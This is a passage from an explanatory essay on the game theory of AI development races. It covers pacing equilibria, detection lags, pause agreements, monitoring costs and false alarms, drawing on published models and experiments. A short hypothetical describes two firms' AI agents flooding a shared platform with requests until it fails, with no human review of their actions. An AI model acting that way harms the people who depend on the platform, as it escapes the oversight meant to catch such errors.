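Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 1/2. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1. The units of time are arbitrary, so these numbers aren't estimates of real risks. One firm has a capability of 0.20, equal to the level of safety, and the other has 0.10. If the leader drops to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

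Against a rival that always races, this slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its current profit, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, because it gains only a short safe period and loses its lead. But if the follower paces once it has drawn level, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 under the model's formulas, well above racing. The table also applies these formulas to two other hazards.

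| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows, rival always races | Leader slows, rival paces once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.370 |

At 0.3, the leader should race even if its rival would cooperate. At 1.1, it should slow down even if its rival won't.

Slowing down works at 1.1 only because the firm is ahead. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two firms, so if they are level and only one slows down, the danger is unchanged. In the illustrative game, this means p₂ equals p₁. Above the upper threshold, always racing stops being an equilibrium because a firm with a small lead would rather slow down, so its threat to race from every position is not credible. Two level firms still need some reason to expect that if one slows down, the other will too.

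### Restraint has to begin in time

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it draws level, while the leader moves no faster than safety or waits for safety to catch up. The two firms pace only after that. An arrangement like this would answer Salib's objection that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place, but it requires the leader to give up its lead.

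It also fails if the firms are already so far ahead of safety that they are unwilling to wait for it to catch up. Suppose the invented firms with thresholds of 5% and 10% face a constant hazard of 8% a year and have a discount rate of 15%. If they start level with each other and with safety, both prefer pacing. But the formulas imply that they would wait at most 2.3 years for safety to catch up. Safety moves at half their racing speed, so after 2.3 years of racing it would need another 2.3 years to draw level. If they race any longer than that, both would rather carry on, although neither the technology nor their attitude to risk has changed.

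### Why faster safety research and patience help

Players give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the same example, the thresholds halve to 2.5% and 5%, so a constant hazard of 8% is now enough to rule out the strategy of always racing.

Faster progress on safety also has an opposing effect, because a race then gets ahead of safety more slowly and so may be less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the first effect, provided that each further step ahead of safety adds no more danger than the one before. That condition rules out a sudden jump in danger at some distant level of capability, which many people fear from AI. Even under the condition, always racing can remain an equilibrium when safety moves nearly as fast as the firms' top speed. This happens if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, and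 rises gently enough, because the firms barely get ahead.

Patience helps here because the hazard tends to grow as the race goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. With a grim trigger, patience helps because a patient side cares more about future punishment. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change which region the firms are in. These results all assume that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, and a delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

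### Short races need more danger

The danger needed for restraint also depends on how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads through a population when its members copy whoever is doing well. Teams race in pairs for a fixed number of rounds. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and conditional teams start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Careless teams move s times as fast, but a team that is careless throughout has probability p of losing everything it has earned.

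In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two careful teams share it. Two careless teams also share it, but they finish s times sooner and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Measured per round, mutual care therefore pays better if 1 > (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

That condition says what would be best for the teams, but carelessness can still spread, because a careless team beats a careful one to the whole prize. Give a careful pair a payoff of 1/2 each, and a careful team that loses to a careless one a payoff of 0. The careless team gets (1 − p)s against a careful rival and half of that against another careless one. Care is risk dominant if 1/2 is more than the sum of those two payoffs, which means

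p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For teams that can move 1.5 times as fast by cutting corners, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, careless teams take over, even though all teams would do better if they were all careful. More competitors raise the upper threshold, to 94% with five teams, because a single careless team can take the prize from all the others.

In a very long race, regular earnings matter more than the distant prize. Suppose teams share 4 in each round, precautions cost each careful team 1, and nobody monitors them. The conditional strategy is then risk dominant over carelessness once the danger exceeds 25%, compared with 78% in the short race. The threshold is lower because a conditional team that meets a careless one loses a little in the first round and then matches it, whereas in a short race it loses the prize by falling behind in that round.

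Mutual care is better for the teams in this long race only if the danger exceeds 50%. When the danger is between 25% and 50%, the teams may therefore be more careful than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But their measure of social welfare counts only the teams' earnings, so the case for encouraging risk-taking is much weaker if accidents also harm people outside the race.

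People may not respond to danger as these thresholds suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a race of this kind in which unsafe choices also brought progress 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. It found no significant difference in safety between maximum private risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had expected participants to be safer at 90%. Many participants still chose unsafe development at the higher risk. The payoffs differed from those of the original model, so this isn't a direct test of the 78% threshold, but it suggests that making haste more dangerous may change behaviour less than the change in incentives would predict.

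### Who pays for an error

For AI systems that act without review, the greed test (a > p₁L) and the fear test (a > (p₂ − p₁)L) depend on how often haste causes an error, who bears the loss, and what happens when both sides are hasty.

In the table below, one fast side causes an accident 2% of the time, and each side affected by an accident loses 10 times the value of the prize.

| Kind of error | Speed beats a slow rival if | Speed beats a fast rival if | Game at a = 0.1 | Game at a = 0.3 |
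|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms only its maker | a > 0.2 | a > 0.2 | slowness dominant | prisoner's dilemma |
| Harms both, and a second fast side adds no risk | a > 0.2 | a > 0 | assurance game | prisoner's dilemma |
| Harms both, and the sides err independently | a > 0.2 | a > 0.196 | slowness dominant | prisoner's dilemma |
| Harms both, and two fast sides raise the risk to 6% | a > 0.2 | a > 0.4 | slowness dominant | chicken |

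A shared loss is a weaker deterrent than a private one of the same total size. If an accident does damage worth 20, a party that causes it and bears all the damage weighs the full 20. If two rivals split the damage equally, the party weighs only 10, and if ten split it, only 2. The earlier example from Tan's model is an extreme case, because no increase in the shared catastrophe could change the point at which deploying first beats following. A loss of 40 that falls on the deployer alone if its system fails would raise that point from 10 to 20.

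Han and colleagues also compare private with shared losses. In their long race, the conditional strategy needs a danger of 50% to be risk dominant if a careless team's disaster also wipes out its careful rival's earnings, compared with 25% if it doesn't. The threshold rises because care no longer protects a team from a careless rival. In the short race, sharing the loss makes little difference because the careful team has already lost the prize.

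Two companies whose agents run on the same AI model may be close to the second row of the table. If both agents would make the same mistake in the same situation, and one mistake would bring down their shared platform, a second hasty company adds little risk. Review by only one company then protects neither, so each has reason to wait for the other to review too.

Errors can also multiply when fast systems react to each other. Suppose one company's agent misreads a brief fault and floods a shared platform with repeated requests. The other company's agent detects the slowdown and does the same, and the platform fails. A person reviewing either agent's actions could have prevented the failure, so the platform is fairly safe unless both agents are fast. At an advantage of 0.3, the game is then chicken, and only one side slows down. Both sides hold back only if a single fast side is dangerous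 enough by itself.

### More accurate AI and better review

More accurate AI makes haste less dangerous, which can break a restraint that was working. In the assurance game from the first section, the speed advantage is 0.15, and the risk of disaster is 3% if one side is fast and 4% if both are. If both sides have settled on being slow, each gets 0.5 and there are no disasters. If better AI then cuts the risks to 1.2% and 1.6%, a side facing a slow rival does better by being fast whenever the speed advantage exceeds 0.12. The advantage is still 0.15, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides rush, each gets 0.34, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 1.6%.

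If the risks fall much further, to 0.3% and 0.4%, both sides still rush but each gets 0.46. Both do worst in between, when AI has just become accurate enough to make restraint unprofitable. In Han and colleagues' short race, the conflict between private and common interest also arises at intermediate levels of danger.

As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint depends on the risk that the sides perceive. An operator who has seen an agent complete thousands of tasks without a serious error may conclude that review is no longer needed, although that record is weak evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred thousand tasks. Accuracy can also lead operators to trust AI with larger decisions. If errors become ten times rarer but each does ten times the damage, p₁L is unchanged and restraint is as worthwhile as before.

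Better review can have the opposite effect on restraint in two ways. First, it can take less time. With risks of 3% and 4% and a speed advantage of 0.4, the illustrative game is a prisoner's dilemma. If quicker review halves the advantage of skipping review, to 0.2, the game becomes an assurance game, because 0.2 is less than the 0.3 that a lone fast side expects to lose. Faster safety research has the same effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it lets firms go faster without running any risk.

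The second way is to catch more errors. If review catches a share k of the dangerous ones, slowing down avoids only that share of the risk, and speed is the better choice against a slow rival once a > kp₁L. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, with a risk of 3%, skipping review is the better choice once the advantage exceeds 0.04. If reviewers caught 89%, the advantage would have to exceed 0.27.

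The 89% in that study came from an automated classifier, which works without waiting for a person. A company can therefore use it on its fast agents, where it would cut the risk of acting without human review from 3% to about 0.3%. That makes haste much safer and removes most of the reason to wait for a person. Human review strengthens restraint only if it catches errors that the fast system's own checks would miss.

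## How soon cheating must be noticed

A grim trigger deters cheating if the other side learns of it after one round, but real rivals may take much longer. Suppose the *detection lag*, the time between a rival's departure from restraint and the moment the other side learns of it, is k rounds. A side that cheats then gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

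R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP,

which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a lag of one round, this is the condition for an ordinary grim trigger. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, where T is 0.6, R is 0.5 and P is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2. If the discount factor is 0.9, δᵏ is 0.206 for a lag of 15 rounds and 0.185 for 16, so restraint is stable only if the lag is 15 rounds or less.

That margin is suspiciously large. If a round is a year, the two sides could go 15 years without checking on each other. The margin is this large partly because a cheater gains only 0.1 a round here, while each side loses 0.4 a round when both race. If T were 0.9, the longest tolerable lag would be six rounds. The formula also assumes that the honest side catches up as soon as it responds, which is often unrealistic.

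### When the lag is long enough to win

Suppose that in each unnoticed round the cheat has a chance w of winning for good, after which it gets T forever. Retaliation then matters only if the contest is still open when the cheating comes to light, and the condition becomes

(δ(1 − w))ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance that the cheat wins in each round, the longest tolerable lag falls from 15 rounds to seven. With an 80% chance, restraint fails even if the lag is a single round. If the cheat is certain to win within the lag, the left-hand side is zero, so restraint fails no matter how patient the two sides are or how harsh the threatened punishment.

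How quickly cheating must be noticed depends on how quickly a cheater could win. A fast executor that can disable a rival's servers in ten minutes will defeat a monitoring system that takes an hour to detect cheating, although an hour's delay would hardly matter in a contest for customers.

### Progress that a rival can't see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study the lag between building an AI model and releasing it. A firm's new capability earns no profit, creates no danger and stays hidden from the rival until a fixed time L has passed. A firm that cheats can develop at full speed, 1, while its rival develops at the pace of safety research, g. By the time the rival notices, the cheating firm is ahead by L(1 − g), and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

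The two hazard thresholds from the model without a lag still apply. Below the lower one, pacing fails at any lag, just as it does without one. Above the upper one, pacing can hold at every lag. Racing would then be a mistake even if the rival never noticed, since the extra growth isn't worth the extra danger. In between, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. For the invented firms with thresholds of 5% and 10% a year and a discount rate of 15%, the model's formulas give these limits:

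| Constant hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 4% | none |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 9% | 14.1 years |
| 10% or more | any |

The lags are long because these firms' profits grow slowly. If every rate in the example, including the hazard and the discount rate, were ten times higher, each lag would be ten times shorter.

Faster monitoring helps only in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their unreleased models. Monitoring can only protect restraint that already exists. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, because a firm tied with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

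### Stopping for good

A pause is easier to trust if it can't be undone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and that a firm that has stopped can never restart. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both have stopped.

In an invented example, a year of development raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. The hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. If one firm has already stopped, the other gains 20% a year by continuing, so it stops when the hazard reaches 20%, after two years.

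If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will continue past two years. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see this and, left alone, will stop too. Continuing would not be worth the danger even if the rival's technology stood still, and it is worth less if the rival also continues. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this upper limit holds in every equilibrium, and that development always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In this example both limits are two years, so both firms stop then.

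That is still later than either firm would like. When both firms develop, each one's profit grows by only 10% a year, so both would prefer to stop together after one year, when the hazard reaches 10%. But if one firm stopped then, its rival would carry on for another year. Perfect observation keeps the race from going on indefinitely, but it doesn't get the firms to stop when both would prefer.

### When news of a stop arrives late

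Fudenberg and Koh then let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. Until the news arrives, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. During the delay, the first firm to stop loses profits to its rival, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing.

If news travels too slowly, stopping first never pays. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually, though equilibria in which both firms stop also exist. To find the longest average delay at which stopping first still pays, Fudenberg and Koh use a version with a constant hazard λ, which is higher than the rate α at which a firm's own development raises its profit. Let β be the rate at which a rival's development lowers that profit, and r the discount rate. The longest average delay is

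(λ − α + β)/(rα).

In the example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard λ is 1. With time measured in years, stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average delay is below 15 years. The limit is this long because a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, so even a small chance of ending the race is valuable. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to seven years.

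When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first. The resulting war of attrition is usually short, because the firm that stops second gains only what it earns before hearing that its rival has stopped, while every further month of joint racing endangers both. Once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

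### Three zones of trust

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh use *trust* to mean the belief that the rival is rational, and so willing to stop under the right conditions. Rational firms can end the race in two ways. Both can stop at the outset without waiting for news, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out.

With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, the model has three zones:

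- **Low trust.** If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below 8.7%, neither ever stops in any equilibrium.
- **Intermediate trust.** Between 8.7% and 17.4%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Neither firm is willing to stop first.
- **High trust.** Above 17.4%, stopping first pays if the rival is likely enough to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability is limited and falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, it is at most 4.4%.

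As detection gets faster, outcomes can get worse before they improve. Suppose trust is 8.3%. The table shows the value of four plans, calculated from the model's formulas, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit. The first two columns of values assume that a rational rival stops at once. The third assumes that it stops when it hears that the first firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop at once | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever | Outcome |
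|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 | both can stop at once, or race forever |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | both race forever |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 | one can stop first and the other follow |

If a firm needs three years to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is so dangerous that the firm does better to stop at once. If it needs only one year, waiting becomes attractive, but then both firms wait, so neither stops and no proof arrives. If it needs only three months, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will quickly follow.

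In this example the problem arises only if trust is between about 7% and 12%, a narrow range that implies deep suspicion. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the range rises to about 34% to 42%, which seems a more plausible level of trust between wary rivals. A modest improvement in monitoring could then do harm, although the model doesn't show how likely real firms are to fall in that range.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of renewed racing might support an earlier stop, but it might also prolong a race past the usual limit. If the danger remained after both firms stopped, they would bear the existing hazard whether or not they stopped, so only a rising hazard would give them a reason to stop. A technology that was more dangerous at every level could then prolong the race, because the firms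 would have less future profit to protect.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Two countries can also pause together while keeping the ability to restart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, finds that such an agreement can become harder to enforce even if nobody cheats. Both countries stop improving their AI, but they keep adding computing power. A secret project that begins later in the pause starts with more computing power, so it needs less time to overtake the other side.

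Gan's main example has a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, according to an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of honest pausing and to 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

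The catch-up time is the leader's *response window*. If inspectors discover a secret project within the window, the leader restarts and both countries race. Otherwise the cheat gets away with it. Gan's invented payoffs, in the usual letters, are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + q, so restraint is at least as good if

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2,

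or about 32%. This is the same ratio as in the grim-trigger condition, with the chance of timely discovery in place of the discount factor.

Keeping that chance at 32% while the window shrinks requires more intensive monitoring, which both countries must pay for. They will refuse the agreement if it leaves them with less than the payoff of 1 they would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average time to discovery that still deters cheating (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
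|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The payoff reaches 1 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last to month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. If the leader needs two months to restart, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

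These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence, and the catch-up time is a judgement rather than a measurement. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, because the leader's research is much faster. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

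Growing computing power makes a pause harder to police, whatever the exact numbers are. A rule that inspectors must discover cheating within a year would be good enough at the start of Gan's pause but useless a year later. Gan suggests tightening the rule over time or scheduling an earlier restart. An agreement that also froze computing power would stop the time inspectors have to discover cheating from shrinking.

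Monitoring at the 32% threshold is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, while the whole gain from cooperating is 1.5. An agreement like this therefore depends on governments weighing the odds much as they do in the model.

The threat to restart also has to be believable, which it may not be if racing is too dangerous. The AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, is far more dangerous than the payoffs above imply, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so detection would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after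 6.1 months. The agreement can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan's model also differs from the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues on which rivals can most easily pause together. In the moratorium model, a pause is easiest between equals, because a laggard has more to gain from racing. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too little time for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, though one could begin if that cost were halved. The two results are compatible because the moratorium model leaves out secret cheating, so equals may be the most willing to agree to a pause but also the least able to enforce it.

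### Seeing capability and seeing restraint

Monitoring can reveal what a rival is able to do or whether it is holding back, and the two kinds of information can have opposite effects. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study only the first kind. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the lower its safety, the likelier it is to cause a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2, and each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The formulas then give these risks:

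| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning, and with these numbers it would rather win safely than take risks to improve its odds. When both capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its safety margin to stay ahead. But if the teams are less hostile and taking risks matters more than capability, making both capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

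This warning is useful, but it doesn't count against monitoring an agreement. Teams in the model choose once and can't respond to what their rivals do, so knowing about a rival's restraint couldn't help them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Inspection raises a different problem, because it is hard for a state to prove its restraint without revealing much else. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another wants to stop it. Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states reach no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

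The historical cases support this. Before the 2003 war, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the world took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept broad limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each state could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

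Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not the secrets that inspections could expose. Suppose inspections exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, a third of its gain from cooperation. By the same formulas, the countries would need a response window of at least 10.3 months, and the agreement would fail before month 6 rather than at month 18.9.

The best monitoring would therefore reveal much about restraint and little about capability. Counting the chips in a data centre probably comes closer to this than reading a laboratory's code. An outside evaluator could also see everything but report only whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, if the rival trusted the evaluator. None of these models allows for false alarms, in which honest behaviour looks like cheating.

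An AI system's capability is often easier to observe than whether people review its actions. A company can learn what its rival's coding agent can do by buying access to the same agent, but this won't reveal whether the rival's engineers check the agent's actions. Logs could show that someone approved each change, but Anthropic's study of approval prompts found that a person can approve a dangerous command without noticing the danger. Proving that people review a weapon's actions is even harder than proving that they review a coding agent's.

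## Whether restraint survives false alarms and fast replies

A rival's sudden burst of output may mean that it has stopped reviewing its agents' actions, or only that its work went unusually well that week. A monitor sensitive enough to catch cheating will sometimes flag an honest side, and under a grim trigger strategy, one false alarm ends restraint permanently.

Suppose both sides see the same alarm, or the same silence, at the end of each round. If both were slow, the alarm goes off with probability f, the *false-alarm rate*. If one of them cheated, it goes off with probability q. After any alarm, both race forever. Let V be the average value of this arrangement per round, which is its total discounted value multiplied by 1 − δ. Each side gets R now, and from the next round on it gets V if there was no alarm and P if there was:

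V = (1 − δ)R + δ[(1 − f)V + fP]

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − δ)R + δfP] / (1 − δ + δf).

In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, R is 0.5, P is 0.1 and T is 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, V is 0.0545/0.145, or about 0.38. Perfect monitoring would give 0.5, so false alarms take away nearly a third of what the sides gain by not racing.

A side that cheats for one round gets (1 − δ)T + δ[(1 − q)V + qP]. Restraint is at least as good if

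δ(q − f)(V − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

The left side is the added risk of an alarm multiplied by what an alarm takes away, and the right side is the gain from one round of cheating. With these numbers, q − f has to be at least 0.01/0.248, or 4%, so the monitor is good enough as long as cheating sets off the alarm in at least 9% of rounds.

| False-alarm rate | Value of restraint | Lowest alarm rate that deters cheating |
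|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.47 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 9.0% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 27.8% |

False alarms also weaken the threat itself. A side that expects restraint to collapse soon anyway has less to lose by cheating.

If the threat is only just strong enough to deter, the two equations combine into

V = R − (T − R)/(q/f − 1).

The loss from false alarms then depends on the ratio q/f, which is how many times more likely an alarm is when somebody has cheated. The ratio is only 1.8 in the example, but a monitor that caught half of all cheating at the same false-alarm rate would raise it to 10, and the loss could fall from 0.12 to 0.01. A grim trigger can't reduce the loss this way, because it punishes every alarm forever, however good the monitor is.

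### Punishments that end

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a member overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The members restrict output until the price drops below a set level, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

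The same idea works for speed. Racing for K rounds takes away only a fraction 1 − δᴷ of what racing forever would, so we multiply V − P by that fraction in both equations. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the results are as follows.

| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Value of restraint | Lowest alarm rate that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 11% |
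| Forever | 0.38 | 9% |

The sides should therefore choose the shortest punishment that still deters cheating, given how often their monitor detects it. If cheating sets off the alarm half the time, one round of racing is enough.

In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, so every punishment falls on innocent parties, and both sides know this when the alarm goes off. They have to race anyway, because excusing false alarms would make cheating safe. Two governments that can talk after an alarm would both prefer to call the punishment off, but the model assumes they carry it out.

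### Forgiveness and contrition

Without a shared alarm, each side has to respond to what it sees the other do. The simplest such rule is *tit for tat*, which starts slow and then copies the rival's last move. It handles errors badly. If company A's agents skip review once by mistake, company B skips review in the next round, A does so in the round after that, and the two keep alternating between payoffs of 0.6 and −0.2, an average of 0.2 each. A further error may restore mutual restraint or leave both sides moving fast. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, the sides eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of fast and slow. Their average payoff is then 0.25, half of what mutual restraint would give them, even if errors are very rare.

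Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare three remedies:

- **Generosity** means overlooking some of the rival's apparent offences. If each side overlooks half of them, an error leads to only one retaliation on average. In the illustrative game, a side could overlook up to 78% and a rival that cheated in every round would still lose by it.
- **Contrition** means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake without answering it. The quarrel is then over in two rounds.
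- **Pavlov** is a rule that changes speed whenever the last payoff was low. After an error both sides go fast, both dislike the result, and both slow down. But against a rival that always races, Pavlov slows down every second round and gets exploited.

In Wu and Axelrod's tournaments and simulations, generous tit for tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors, and contrite tit for tat did even better against players who had. The Pavlov strategy was not robust.

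They studied errors in carrying out a choice, whereas a false alarm is an error in observing one. Contrition fails after a false alarm because the wrongly accused side has done nothing to be contrite about, so it sees its rival's retaliation as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Both contrition and generosity can help when a company finds that its agents skipped review because of a wrong setting, but only generosity helps when the rival's monitor is at fault.

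### How people handle errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at Harvard. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another with the same partner. A computer reversed each intended move with a fixed probability. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so a partner's defection might have been an accident.

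With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, players cooperated 78% of the time when there were no errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16, and 59% with a rate of 1/8. The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant. These payoffs have roughly the same balance of temptation and punishment as the illustrative game. Grim triggers would have done much worse, because at an error rate of 1/16 for each player, only about a third of eight-round games would pass without any error.

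Players avoided this by being slow to retaliate. When the error rate was 1/16, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 77% of the time, compared with 42% when there were no errors. Many seem to have waited for two or three defections in a row, and several said afterwards that they had attributed the first one to chance. But cooperation fell to 32% with the least favourable payoffs and an error rate of 1/8, conditions under which no cooperative equilibrium exists.

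A cheat can exploit this kind of leniency. A player who forgives and retaliates only after two defections in a row loses to one who defects every other round, and Fudenberg and colleagues find that this lenient strategy is not an equilibrium in any of their games. A harsher version, which never forgives after two bad rounds in a row, is an equilibrium with the most favourable payoffs, but only because errors happen. A single defection would otherwise go unpunished, whereas an error in the next round can now trigger permanent punishment.

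Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and got a significant result in the same direction, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

### Copying a rival's haste

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* used neutral labels for the choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han told participants they were companies racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 172 pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player in front at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything. The probability of this loss rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

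The researchers had also registered a prediction in advance that each person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The data didn't support this prediction or the one about maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. The 10% group is a weak comparison because the researchers added it after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe play isn't significant once the analysis controls for differences like this between the groups.

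The exploratory finding that players followed their opponent's unsafe choices has stronger support, but it is only an association, and it becomes borderline (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model the researchers had registered. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, each step of lead (the distance one safe choice covers) was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this is significant only when the analysis accounts for the player's first move. After making an unsafe choice themselves, however, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option again.

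Participants saw each other's moves without error, so the experiment doesn't test false alarms, but it does give a rough idea of how far the effects of one might spread. An increase of 80 to 90% in the odds would turn a 50% chance of an unsafe choice into about 65%. One misread move would then make unsafe play about 15 percentage points more likely in the next round and, if the opponent responded in the same way, about 2 points more likely in the round after that. The effect of a false alarm would therefore fade quickly among people who copy this loosely, but not among programs that copy every move exactly.

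### When a fast reply helps

Cheating benefits a player only until the rival responds, so faster replies should make restraint easier. Friedman and Oprea tested this in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) with students in California, who played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. Some could change their choice at any moment and saw their partner's choice immediately, some had eight moves per game, and some had only one.

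The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% with continuous play, 25% with eight moves and 0% with one. In the hardest version, with a large temptation and a mild punishment, the median was 81% with continuous play and 0% with eight moves. In later tests, cooperation rose steadily with the number of moves and came close to the continuous-play level at one move per second.

Players took a median of 0.6 seconds to answer a defection, so whoever defected first rarely gained as much as a cent. Most players who defected early soon returned to cooperation. Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds, even though everyone knew when the minute would end. By the usual reasoning back from a known last round, both players should have defected from the start.

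Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a patient player can lose. Let τ be the time it takes to respond, as a share of the whole game. Compared with the best possible plan, a player who never defects first loses at most

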